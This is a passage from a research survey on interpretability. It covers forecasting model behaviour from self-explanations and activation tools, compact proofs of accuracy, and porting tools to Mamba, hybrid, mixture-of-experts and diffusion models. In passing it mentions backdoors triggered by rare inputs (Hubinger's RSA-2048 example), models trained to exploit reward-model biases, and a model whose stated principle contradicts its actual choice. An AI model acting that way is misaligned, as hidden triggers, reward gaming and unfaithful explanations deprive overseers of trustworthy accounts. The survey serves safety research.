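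The score also depends on who makes the forecasts. Explanations added 11 or 12 points for the three weaker predictors and about five for the two stronger ones, which had less room to improve. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found a similar pattern with yes-or-no general knowledge questions. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one, and they helped people too. The size of the gain varied with how the researchers reworded the questions.

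An average gain can hide bad failures. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, about 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong forecast. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men, contrary to that principle.

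### Interpretability tools on the same test

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools that read activations improve forecasts of behaviour that nobody planted. An agent searched a model's replies, mostly to real users' prompts, for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompt to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short function, randomNum(max, min), in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed the parameters to a and b, the error occurred in only 1 of 30. The original names had apparently suggested a range that the code did not produce.

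Claude Opus 4.8 forecast whether each prompt edit of this kind would change the behaviour, either from the transcript alone or with up to five uses of an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. The correct answer was yes if the edit moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it moved the rate by at most 15.

None of the three tools improved the forecasts for either model. They also didn't help when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the forecasts, or when Claude Fable 5 spent a night searching for better prompts and settings. The tools' output usually mentioned both the thing the edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever linked the two. When an edit changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's text explicitly named the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

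All three tools had helped in earlier audits of models with planted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted secret is easy to notice because it often shows up in the activations as a concept that is not in the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is more often something in the prompt itself, so finding it among the active concepts reveals little. They also re-examined the published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had helped to debug Claude, including the replies in Russian. In each case, an Opus model could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour, which weakens some of the best evidence that the tools help with problems nobody planted.

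The test left out activation patching and steering, because an agent that can change the model's activations comes close to running the experiment it is supposed to forecast. The results are therefore evidence about tools that read activations, not circuit analysis.

Evidence from small models is more encouraging. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained hundreds of transformers on simple tasks in which several rules fit the familiar data perfectly but disagree on unfamiliar data. A model's attention patterns on the familiar data showed which rule it had learned, which its accuracy on that data could not. However, ablation showed that some of these patterns suppressed the rule they predicted. In those cases the predictions were right even though the obvious causal explanation, that the pattern produces the rule, was wrong.

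*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) applies a related idea to language models on five tasks, including indirect object identification. The researchers find the mechanism behind a model's correct answers on familiar inputs, then predict a correct answer on an unfamiliar input if the model uses the same mechanism there. The check requires running the model on the new input, so the method is better suited to flagging likely errors than to forecasting them before the model runs.

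### Turning an explanation into a proof

A proof demands more than a forecast, because nobody can prove something by relying on a pattern that merely happens to go with the behaviour. Anyone can prove how accurate a model is by running it on every possible input, if there are few enough of them. That requires no understanding, and it is a very long proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, reasoned that a good explanation should allow shortcuts. They wrote programs $C$ that calculate a number from a model's weights, and proved that for any model $M$ of the kind they studied,

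$$C(M) \le \text{accuracy of } M.$$

The number of arithmetic operations that $C$ performs is a proxy for the length of the proof. A better explanation should give a shorter proof, a higher guaranteed accuracy, or both. The program has to use the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out, which an ordinary ablation does not do.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one attention head and no MLP. There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and the models got 99.92% of them right on average.

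The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, and copies what it attends to. If the input is 12, 50, 49, 3, 50 gets a little over three quarters of the attention, 49 gets nearly all the rest, and the model outputs 50. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

| Proof | What it relies on | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | nothing about the mechanism | $2^{47}$ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
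| Cubic | how attention combines its inputs | $2^{25}$ (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | also that attention depends mainly on a number's size | $2^{21}$ (2 million) | 70.2% |

The cubic proof is so named because the computation it needs grows with the cube of how many different numbers the model can receive. It checks only simple inputs, which contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other. For the input (12, 50, 49, 3), these include (12, 50, 12, 3) and (49, 50, 49, 3). Gross and colleagues proved that if a model of this kind gets all the related simple inputs right, it must get the original right too. Checking only simple inputs and reusing some intermediate results makes the proof about four million times shorter than brute force, while lowering the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points.

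The sub-cubic proof is another 16 times shorter. It groups all numbers well below the largest and assumes the most harmful one each time. The guaranteed accuracy falls to 70.2%, though the models' actual accuracy is unchanged. A cruder version of about the same length guarantees only 34.9%, because it bounds two parts of the model separately, which in effect lets the same number take a different value in each.

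Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was also higher for models whose attention was closer to the simple pattern that the explanation assumes. A measure of understanding should be higher when the explanation fits the model better.

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless noise. An explanation always leaves small errors, which mostly don't accumulate in practice. But unless researchers know why, their proof has to allow for the case where the errors do accumulate. When the team simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless.

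### Other networks, up to 2026

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to test competing explanations. Their networks have one hidden layer and no attention, and learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Earlier researchers had published two explanations of such networks, but Wu and colleagues could not derive a useful guarantee from either. Their own explanation led to a proof that runs three times faster than brute force and guarantees at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The proofs separated the explanations more clearly than judging their plausibility would have, but the new explanation is also incomplete, because it did not yield this guarantee for the other 55% of the networks.

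Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, analyzed a model with an MLP, which the number-comparing transformers lacked. The model adds numbers modulo 59, as on a clock with 59 hours. They found that its neurons act like the rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve. They used this to prove that the estimate's relative error is at most 48–70%, depending on which part of the calculation they checked. The actual error is 3–5%. The bound is informative because it is below 100%, but it is loose even for a network this small.

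People had to write all these proofs by hand for each kind of model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate the work with a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but describes many layers with one set of features. Let $\varepsilon_\ell$ be the largest possible gap between the real activations at layer $\ell$ and the crosscoder's version of them. Then

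$$\varepsilon_\ell \le K_\ell\,\varepsilon_{\ell-1} + \tau_\ell,$$

where $K_\ell$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference and $\tau_\ell$ is the new error it adds. If each of four layers could magnify a difference tenfold, an initial gap of 0.01 could grow to 100 even with no new error. The researchers tried the method on a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. They got meaningful bounds within a single MLP layer but not for the whole model.

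In September 2026, Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, reported proofs about larger models, including GPT-2, but of a more limited claim. They did not prove anything about the models' answers. They proved that a transcoder or sparse autoencoder stays within some distance $\delta$ of what it imitates, not just on one sentence but throughout a region of activations around it that covers versions with synonyms. For a transcoder $T$ and a region $\mathcal{H}$, the claim is

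$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(h) - T(h) \rVert_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H},$$

so no single coordinate is off by more than $\delta$. In GPT-2 the gap was substantial at every layer and generally worse in later ones. Retraining a sparse autoencoder with the proof in mind cut its $\delta$ by about 90%, but the proof still guaranteed that only two or three of the 20 most active features would survive a change of wording. Some of this instability belongs to the model, which changed its own next token after 21% of single-synonym swaps. The proofs also cover one layer at a time. Current verification programs cannot follow a region of inputs through the whole network, so the researchers built each region from activations they had observed at that layer.

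### Objections and replies

Prediction can succeed without any knowledge of a model's internals, as the swapped explanations show. Evaluators can address part of this problem by scoring tools on how much they improve on a predictor that sees only behaviour. They can address more of it by choosing cases like those of Li and colleagues, where models behave identically on every familiar input.

A related complaint is that the forecasts are pointless, since anyone could run the edited prompt and see what happens. Karvonen and colleagues accept this and defend the test as a proxy. People most need interpretability tools for questions that no experiment on the prompt can answer, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested drove a behaviour. A tool that can't explain behaviour when people can check its explanation deserves less trust on these questions. The test should also work on a Mamba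 model, since it only requires sampling the model's replies, although someone would have to train the tools for it first. Each investigation costs a dollar or two.

Rare failures are a harder problem. If a model fails in one conversation in a million, it takes about three million random tests to have a 95% chance of seeing a single failure. Testing also cannot reveal a failure if testers cannot produce its trigger. Hubinger's example is a model that behaves perfectly until someone shows it the factors of RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody has managed to factor it. Sharkey and colleagues expect knowledge of internal mechanisms to help with such backdoors, because an investigator might find the mechanism without triggering it. However, no forecasting study described here has shown this working on a rare failure in a large model.

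Proofs can cover inputs that nobody has run, but a guarantee of average accuracy still allows rare failures. The 95.31% guarantee leaves about 790,000 inputs on which the model might be wrong, and a backdoor could be triggered by just one of them. Someone could run the model on all of those inputs because the task is so small, but a language model would have far too many to check. A proof also requires an exact definition of success, which is easy to give for finding the largest of four numbers, but nobody has one for honesty.

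Supporters of proofs could accept weaker standards. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions about noise with estimates of how errors typically combine, which would sacrifice certainty but help the method scale. Hubinger floated a weaker standard that developers could attempt now, which would require them to explain every failure after it happened. He thought meeting this standard might be enough to prevent future catastrophes, provided that the early failures were recoverable.

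The standard is also less neutral between architectures in practice than it is in principle. The shortcut in the cubic proof depends on how a single layer of attention combines its inputs, so it doesn't help with Mamba's memory or a router's choice of experts. An architecture could therefore score badly because its mathematics is awkward or because few people have worked on it, even if its models are no harder to understand.

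## Whether tools built for transformers read other architectures correctly

On any view of maturity, a new architecture's rating depends on how well tools built for transformers work on it. If they need little change, researchers can start with most of the existing tools. But the tools may also run without errors and still give wrong results about the model. The first features and circuits found with them may then be wrong, and so may any rating based on those findings.

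Porting a tool takes four steps:

1. Get software access to the activations the tool needs.
2. Redefine the units it works on, for example by finding a counterpart to an attention head.
3. Retrain whatever the tool learned from the old model, such as the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder.
4. Validate the results again on the new architecture.

The TransformerLens library names points in a transformer where researchers can read or replace activations, such as a head's attention pattern, but many of these names don't apply to a model without heads. The nnsight library is more general because it works with the modules of almost any model written in PyTorch, but a module may not expose what the researcher wants. For example, fast versions of Mamba update the memory inside a single GPU routine without storing its value at each token, so a researcher has to run slower code to see it.

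Access can also fail without an error message. Some models run the same layers several times for each token. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) found that a standard activation recorder keeps only the values from the last pass through those layers.

A tool retrained for a new architecture can keep its name but do a different job. The sparse autoencoders that Bricken and colleagues trained usually had many more features than the layer had neurons. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, the sparse autoencoder for Mamba instead compresses 768 numbers into 230. That can be a useful summary, but it isn't designed to separate overlapping features.

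### Rewriting a recurrence as attention

Mamba has no attention heads, but researchers can calculate something similar from its equations. Leaving out a direct connection from input to output, a state space layer computes

$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t s_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the layer's input at token $t$, $s_t$ is its memory and $y_t$ is its output. $A_t$ controls how much of the memory survives, $B_t$ what the layer writes to it and $C_t$ what the layer reads from it. In Mamba all three can change with the input. Substituting the first equation into itself repeatedly gives

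$$y_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{t,j}\, x_j, \qquad \alpha_{t,j} = C_t A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{j+1} B_j.$$

As in attention, the output is a weighted sum of the current and earlier inputs, where $\alpha_{t,j}$ is the weight that token $t$ gives to token $j$. For example, if the memory is a single number, with $B$ and $C$ equal to 1 and $A$ always 0.5, then the current token gets a weight of 1, the one before it 0.5, and the one before that 0.25. If $A$ is 0 at some token, that token and all later ones give zero weight to everything before it.

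Ali, Zimerman and Wolf used this implicit attention to draw attention maps for Mamba. The rewriting is exact for this part of the layer, but the maps have a somewhat different meaning from a transformer's. The weights can be negative and need not add up to 1, and each channel of the layer has its own set. A weight can be large only if the information survives every step between $j$ and $t$, so changing any token between them can change the weight.

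The bottleneck study used implicit attention to define its units. It averaged the attention maps over heads, used the result to weight the memory's values at different tokens, and looked for "subspaces" of the weighted sum that varied strongly and whose removal hurt predictions. Multiplying the chosen activations by 2 or 5 improved performance by an average of 8.27% across seven state space models and six benchmarks, without benchmark-specific tuning.

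This is good evidence that the intervention is useful, but weaker evidence that the researchers had found a bottleneck. In the 130-million-parameter Mamba, 668 of the 768 subspaces (87%) qualified, and changing nearly everything in a layer can help for reasons unrelated to the explanation that suggested the change.

### What carries over to Mamba and RWKV

Some tools need much less adaptation. In *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025) tried three such tools on Mamba and RWKV and concluded that they largely work "out-of-the-box".

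One of the tools tested was steering, which adds a vector calculated from answers that do and don't show a behaviour. In a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.2 in a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. It had little effect on some behaviours, such as flattery, in either model. In RWKV the effects were smaller than in Llama 2 but more consistent. Adding a vector to the memory also worked, although steering in both places at once had less effect than the sum of the two separate effects.

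They also trained tuned lenses, which are simple maps from a layer's activations to a prediction of the model's final output. These show how the prediction develops from layer to layer. As in transformers, the predictions improved steadily with depth. But in Mamba's early layers, the lens mostly returned the input tokens, because this Mamba model uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to write them out. This difference could mislead someone.

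In the most demanding test, Paulo and colleagues trained models to answer a type of question correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and wrongly when it contained the name Bob. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to recognise correct answers using easy questions with Alice. They tested it on hard questions with Bob, where the model's own answers were unreliable. They ran this test on Mamba and a matching transformer but not on RWKV.

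The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random true case above a random false one, so random guessing scores 0.5. One standard probe scored 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on the transformer. A related method, which flags unusual activations rather than a pattern specified in advance, scored slightly lower on Mamba (0.79) than on the transformer (0.84).

These results are encouraging, but the tools tested rely on the residual stream, which Mamba and RWKV share with transformers. The tuned lens needs little else, and the probes read only from the residual stream. Paulo and colleagues did not test circuit methods.

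In 2024, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau used activation patching to trace factual recall in Mamba. They found a pattern familiar from transformers, in which middle layers matter most at the last token of the subject and later layers matter most at the end of the prompt. They also inserted new facts by editing the weights. In the same year, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso partly explained how Mamba handles indirect object identification, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found that most of the relevant information passed through layer 39, and they identified a circuit for the task using an adapted form of attribution patching.

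Their study also found a difference between Mamba and transformers that matters for patching. Before its memory update, each Mamba layer applies a short convolution that mixes a token's information with that of its neighbours. In layer 39, this convolution moved the names one position forward. *Towards Universality* (Junxuan Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that most features in Mamba and a transformer are similar and that their induction circuits have an analogous structure. It also reports the same shift, which it calls the "off-by-one" motif, in which Mamba writes information about a token into its memory at the next position.

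Suppose a researcher wants to know how Mamba completes A B C A B, and patches the memory update at the position of C. If the model writes C to memory one step later, the patch may do almost nothing, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the memory isn't involved. The code would have run correctly, and the same experiment would make sense in a transformer. The two teams found this shift by different methods, which is reassuring. But someone had to look for it, and the September 2026 comparison of features in Mamba and Pythia could not have revealed it by matching features alone.

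### A lens that needs only activations and gradients

A tool should be easier to port to another architecture if its definition doesn't mention attention heads or any other part of a transformer. The Jacobian lens is a good test of this idea. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduced the lens, which lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, now or later in the text.

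The lens starts from a gradient calculation of how a small change to the activation $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, would change the final layer's activations at that token and later ones. The result is a table of slopes called a Jacobian. Averaging over tokens and 1,000 prompts gives one matrix per layer:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

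To read an activation, the researcher multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and applies the model's final step, which turns activations into scores for words. The averaging is meant to separate what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say from its effect in one context. In a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the lens's output included "reward" and "bias".

This requires activations, gradients and an output vocabulary, but no dictionary or labelled examples. Researchers still have to choose which activations to read. In a transformer the residual stream is the natural choice, but Mamba also carries information in its memory.

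Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, fitted lenses to both the residual stream and the recurrent memory of several Mamba models. They tested them on questions that require an unstated intermediate step. For example, a question about the northern neighbour of the US state with the Space Needle should lead the model to represent Seattle, which the prompt never names. In Mamba-2, the lens on one layer's memory ranked Seattle first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, Seattle dropped out of the top 100 at every layer while the model processed "its northern border", and returned only at the end. Someone using the lens in the standard way, on the residual stream, would have concluded that the model had stopped representing Seattle.

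The table gives Mamba-2's scores on five of the six types of task. A score of 1 would mean that the expected concept always ranked first in at least one layer, and a score of 0 would mean that it never reached the top 100. The last column is a control in which the researchers scrambled the memory's coordinates before combining the memory with the residual stream.

| Task | Residual stream | Memory | Both | Both, memory scrambled |
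|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with several steps | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.431 |
| Order of operations in arithmetic | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.515 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.117 |
| Correcting typos | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.350 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.092 |

Reading the memory clearly helps with arithmetic and typos. For poetry, most of the gain remains in the scrambled control, so that part can't come from what the memory holds. The residual stream is sometimes the better place to look. For a question about the month whose birthstone is emerald, "May" appeared in the residual stream but never reached the memory lens's top 100.

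The choice of layers also changed the results. Wang and Reid counted how many words from a long list they could recover from Mamba-1's memory. The figure rose from 0.3 to 7.5 when they fitted lenses to all 63 available layers instead of a small selection. An apparent trend across generations of Mamba disappeared once they used the same layer coverage for each.

The lens worked less well for editing than for reading. Wang and Reid swapped one intermediate concept for another and checked whether the answer changed to match. It did in 6 or 7 of 90 cases in the Mamba models and 5 of 90 in Pythia, the transformer they used as a control, so the poor result is not specific to Mamba. These models also often failed the original questions. On a simpler task, a stronger edit put the new concept among Mamba-2's five most likely next words in 333 of 335 trials. But on the two-step questions, it often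 made models name the concept instead of using it. For example, if the edit replaces Einstein with Newton in a question about a first name, the right answer is "Isaac", and an answer of "Newton" shows only that the edit reached the output.

### Layers that run more than once

Looped models raise the separate question of where the lens's target should be. Ouro runs its 48 layers four times, and Huginn runs a core of four layers repeatedly, 16 times in Wang and Reid's tests. Wang and Reid treated each pass through a layer as a separate layer, so the gradient calculation needs no approximation.

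With the final layer as the target, as in a normal transformer, the lens on Ouro still showed mostly punctuation during the first three loops. Separate lenses fitted to the end of each loop showed meaningful concepts from the second loop onwards, so the original lens had missed content that was there.

The difference comes from Ouro's training, which makes the activations at the end of each loop directly readable as word predictions. The next loop then converts them into its own representation, so a single average matrix can't track a concept from one loop to the next. In a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, the researchers could find Italy on both sides of a loop boundary, but the lens could not map it across the boundary. In Huginn, the lens worked across about two repetitions.

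In looped models, the effect of an edit depends on which loops it covers. An edit to Ouro must be repeated in every remaining loop, because each loop tends to rebuild the original content. In Huginn, editing only the last two or so loops works as well as editing them all. A researcher who made one early edit and saw no effect could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model doesn't use the concept.

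Wang and Reid compared the looped models Ouro and Huginn with Qwen3.6-27B, which they describe as a standard transformer. It is probably a hybrid, since its predecessor, Qwen3.5-27B, has 48 linear-attention layers and 16 ordinary attention layers. This makes the comparison weak evidence about what looping alone changes, but it doesn't affect their findings within Ouro and Huginn.

Tools need similar adjustments for models that reason in activations instead of in text. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) had to extend activation patching to cover several internal reasoning tokens between the question and the answer.

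### Hybrids of attention and memory

Few leading models are now pure state space models. Hybrid models combine layers of ordinary attention with layers of linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size memory and, in the broad sense used here, includes Mamba. According to *Empowering Hybrid Attention Models on NPUs* (2026), Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 have about three linear-attention layers for each ordinary one. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes the internal dynamics of hybrids as poorly understood.

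Studying only the attention heads in a hybrid can miss part of how it retrieves information from the prompt. Earlier research largely credited the ordinary attention layers with this retrieval, but *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) shows that linear-attention layers also play a part. Zeng, Feng and Chen gave models a list of eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and asked for the value of one key. In Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters, an ordinary attention layer looks up the answer, but the three linear-attention layers just before it determine which entry it looks up.

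The evidence depends on the choice of test. When the researchers removed those three layers, the share of the lookup layer's attention on the correct entry fell from 83% to 6%, but accuracy stayed at 100% because later attention layers compensated. An ablation scored only by accuracy would have missed the three layers' involvement. The researchers then copied the layers' output at the last token from a prompt about one key into a prompt about another. The model gave the first key's value in 99% of cases, while copying from any other group of linear-attention layers had no effect.

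Single layers would also have been the wrong unit to study, because removing or copying one linear-attention layer at a time did little, except at the first layer. In larger Qwen3.5 models, Zeng and colleagues found the same job spread over a chain of groups, each followed by its own lookup layer, so the three-layer unit may not suit every model in the family.

The mechanism seems to exist outside Qwen. Granite 4.0, a hybrid from IBM, uses Mamba-2 for its linear attention. When Zeng and colleagues replaced layers in Granite with the equivalent layers from Qwen3.5, retrieval accuracy returned to 92–94% without changes to either model's weights. This is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than matching features would be, though only for one simple task.

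### Patches that change the route

In a mixture of experts, a patch can change which experts the later layers select. A layer's output is

$$y = \sum_{e \in T(z)} g_e(z)\, E_e(h),$$

where $h$ is the input, $E_e$ is an expert, $z$ is the router's list of scores, $T(z)$ is the set of experts with the highest scores and $g_e$ is the weight each one gets.

Suppose a router picks only the expert it scores highest, and it scores expert X at 2.00 and expert Y at 1.99. X adds 3 to the right answer's score, and Y adds 1. If a patch in an earlier layer lowers the router's score for X by 0.02, the router switches to Y and the right answer's score falls by 2. Attribution patching would miss the switch because it estimates the patch's effect from slopes, which describe only changes too small to make the router switch.

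Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, measured how much this matters in Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. They replaced active experts in up to three layers and compared the actual change in the model's preference between two answers with a gradient-based prediction. In Qwen3.6, the average error was 0.0553, but it fell to 0.000249, about 220 times smaller, when they forced later layers to keep their original experts. In Gemma 4, it fell by a factor of almost 90. The interventions still had more than 90% of their usual effect on average, so the error did not fall just because there was less to predict.

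Increasing the number of gradient samples from five to 20 left the error for Qwen3.6 almost unchanged, at 0.0569. Xu and colleagues therefore added an estimate of the effect of switching experts, which cut the error by 60–63% in Qwen3.6 and 22–47% in Gemma 4. Of the five combinations of experts with the largest effects in Qwen3.6, the gradient method identified 63% on average and the corrected method 79%. However, the correction currently takes more computation than running the interventions themselves.

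Fixing the route gives cleaner results, but it shows only what an expert's output does when later layers use the same experts. In normal use, the output can also change the route, and that change is part of the expert's effect. A faithful account of a mixture of experts probably needs to measure the effect both with the route fixed and with it free to change.

Steering has the same difficulty, since a vector added to change behaviour can also change the router's scores. *RARE* (2026) removes the part of the vector that the router can detect. If the router multiplies activations by a matrix $R$, and the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the rows of $R$, then the corrected vector is

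$$\delta' = (I - QQ^\top)\,\delta, \qquad \text{so that } R\delta' = 0.$$

This protects only the layer being edited, so RARE makes a similar correction in later layers.

It is also unclear whether tools should treat single experts or groups of experts as the unit of analysis. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, disrupted prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" and tested which activations from a normal run restored the model's preference for "Virginia". In Qwen3, one of the 128 experts in layer 44 accounted for about half of the recovery the whole layer produced. In Mixtral, the expert they selected in the same way produced less recovery than other active experts, but the pair the router had chosen produced more than other pairs. They kept the route fixed throughout, so they did not measure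 the effect of changing it.

Other researchers look at paths through several layers. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) cites work in which single experts had mixed meanings but multi-layer paths grouped tokens by a single function. In the paper's own experiments, steering models along such paths could change the format of the generated text but not its concepts. Even if Cammarata is right that most neurons in these models have one main job, that doesn't settle whether a circuit should consist of neurons, experts, pairs or paths.

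### Text that appears in several rounds

Using a sparse autoencoder on a diffusion language model requires some new choices. In each round, the model receives a text with some tokens masked and predicts the masked tokens. Activations can therefore come from masked or visible positions, and Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, trained separate autoencoders for each. They also had to choose whether to steer all positions or only those still masked, and they repeated the intervention in each of 30 rounds.

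The dictionaries produced features that a language model could describe, and steering with them often worked better than in comparable transformers. But replacing activations in the early layers of a model called Dream with a reconstruction from only a few features sometimes lowered the model's loss. This makes measures such as loss recovered harder to interpret, because a score can exceed 100% when the reconstruction improves the model's computation instead of copying it faithfully.

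Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared circuits in two diffusion models, Dream and DiffuLLaMA, with circuits in the autoregressive models they were retrained from, Qwen2.5 and Llama 2. They used attribution patching with integrated gradients to pick the 1,000 most important connections in each model. To keep the comparison fair, they changed the same information in the prompts for both models in a pair, left the pattern of masks unchanged, and used only examples that both models solved.

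On indirect object identification, Qwen2.5 and Dream shared about 320 of their 1,000 connections, and the other pair shared about 160. On a puzzle that asks for a calculation that reaches a target number, the pairs shared only about 16 and 60. The important connections for the puzzle also moved much earlier in the network, from about layer 17 to layer 5 on average. Ablations gave evidence that the parts the method found were important.

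The task had a large effect on how many connections the models shared, but the effect differed between the pairs. When the models filled a gap in the middle of a text, Qwen2.5 and Dream shared about 370 connections, more than on indirect object identification, while the other pair shared about 35. The diffusion models had inherited their weights as well as their architecture from the originals, yet a circuit found in an original was still a poor guide to its diffusion version. Tools therefore have to be validated again after changes in training or use, as well as after changes in architecture.

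### Architectures that machines design

ASI-Arch, the system that found the 105 designs mentioned at the start, searched among linear attention designs, starting from DeltaNet, a relative of the layers in Qwen3.5. Its best designs mostly recombined known parts, such as gates and short convolutions. So researchers could probably write many of them as implicit attention, and tools that read the residual stream should need little adaptation.

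There seems to be no published circuit for any of the 105 machine-designed architectures, and the discussion of architectures beyond transformers by Barez and colleagues mentions no study of one. The off-by-one shift in Mamba shows that a model built from familiar parts can still have unfamiliar circuits. Short convolutions are common in the machine-designed architectures too, so it would be sensible to check early whether these models also write a token's information into memory one position late.

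## Whether a score means the same thing in two architectures

Suppose that a tool works correctly on both a transformer and a Mamba model, and scores 90% on the transformer and 75% on Mamba. The two percentages may be on different scales, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, so the higher score does not by itself show that the tools for transformers are more mature.

### Measurement invariance

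Psychologists have the same problem when they give a questionnaire to people in different countries. They want two people with the same level of a trait to have the same chance of getting each score, whatever group they belong to. This property is measurement invariance. If $Y$ is the score, $\eta$ the trait and $g$ the group, it requires

$$P(Y \mid \eta, g) = P(Y \mid \eta).$$

In the usual model, a person's answer to one question is

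$$Y = \tau_g + \lambda_g\,\eta + \varepsilon.$$

The loading $\lambda_g$ is how much the answer rises for each unit of the trait, the intercept $\tau_g$ is the expected answer when the trait is at zero, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Psychologists test three levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before:

- Configural invariance requires that the same questions measure the trait in every group.
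- Metric invariance also requires equal loadings. As *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* explains, a one-unit increase in the trait then means the same thing in every group, so researchers can compare how the trait relates to other things.
- Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts, and researchers need it before they can compare the groups' averages.

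*Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* states that scores cannot be compared across groups at all if even configural invariance fails.

For interpretability, the trait is the real quality of the available explanations, and the groups are architectures. The share of attention heads explained fails at the configural level for Mamba because Mamba has no attention heads. Loadings differ if the same improvement in a tool raises the score more in one architecture than in another. Intercepts differ if tools that explain nothing score higher in one architecture than in another, which the random-weights test can reveal. If an untrained transformer scored 78% and an untrained Mamba scored 40%, then 80% on the trained models would be a poor result for the transformer's tools and a good one for Mamba's.

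Psychologists can estimate loadings and intercepts from thousands of respondents. Interpretability researchers usually have only a few models of each architecture, and they cannot observe the real quality of an explanation. They mostly have to judge whether a score is likely to be comparable across architectures from how it is constructed.

Capability tests have a similar problem. *Position* (2025) argues that nobody can claim measurement invariance for MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, when developers have fine-tuned the models to different degrees on different data. A leaderboard can still rank models usefully, but measurement requires stronger properties than ranking.

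### Different baselines for the same damage

Loss recovered, the share of a model's performance that survives when a reconstruction replaces its activations, depends on a baseline. Take two models that each have a loss of 3.0, which rises to 3.2 with the reconstruction. Ablating the activations raises the loss to 5.0 in one model and 3.8 in the other. The scores are

$$\frac{5.0-3.2}{5.0-3.0} = 90\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{3.8-3.2}{3.8-3.0} = 75\%.$$

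The reconstruction did the same damage to both models. The score of 90% is higher only because the ablation hurt that model more.

The ablation baseline could easily do less damage in some architectures than in others. Mamba-130m has 24 layers and Pythia-160m has 12, so ablating the output of one Mamba layer probably removes a smaller share of the model's computation. Other layers may also compensate for the ablated one, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small. Circuit scores that subtract the performance of an ablated model, such as the faithfulness score in the MIB benchmark, have the same weakness.

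One remedy is to report the rise in loss itself, which is 0.2 for both models. But this is an average per token, and the models may use different tokenizers, which split text into tokens. *Lost in Translation* (2026) points out that tokenizers produce very different numbers of tokens for the same content in different languages, so scores based on likelihood are not in the same units. Two models with different tokenizers have this problem even in one language. If one tokenizer splits a page into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,500, a rise of 0.2 per token adds 200 units of loss to the page for the first model and 300 for the second. Dividing the total by the number of characters solves this. Even then, equal rises can come from different kinds of damage, since one model might get slightly worse at everything while the other loses the ability to close brackets.

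### Counting parts of different sizes

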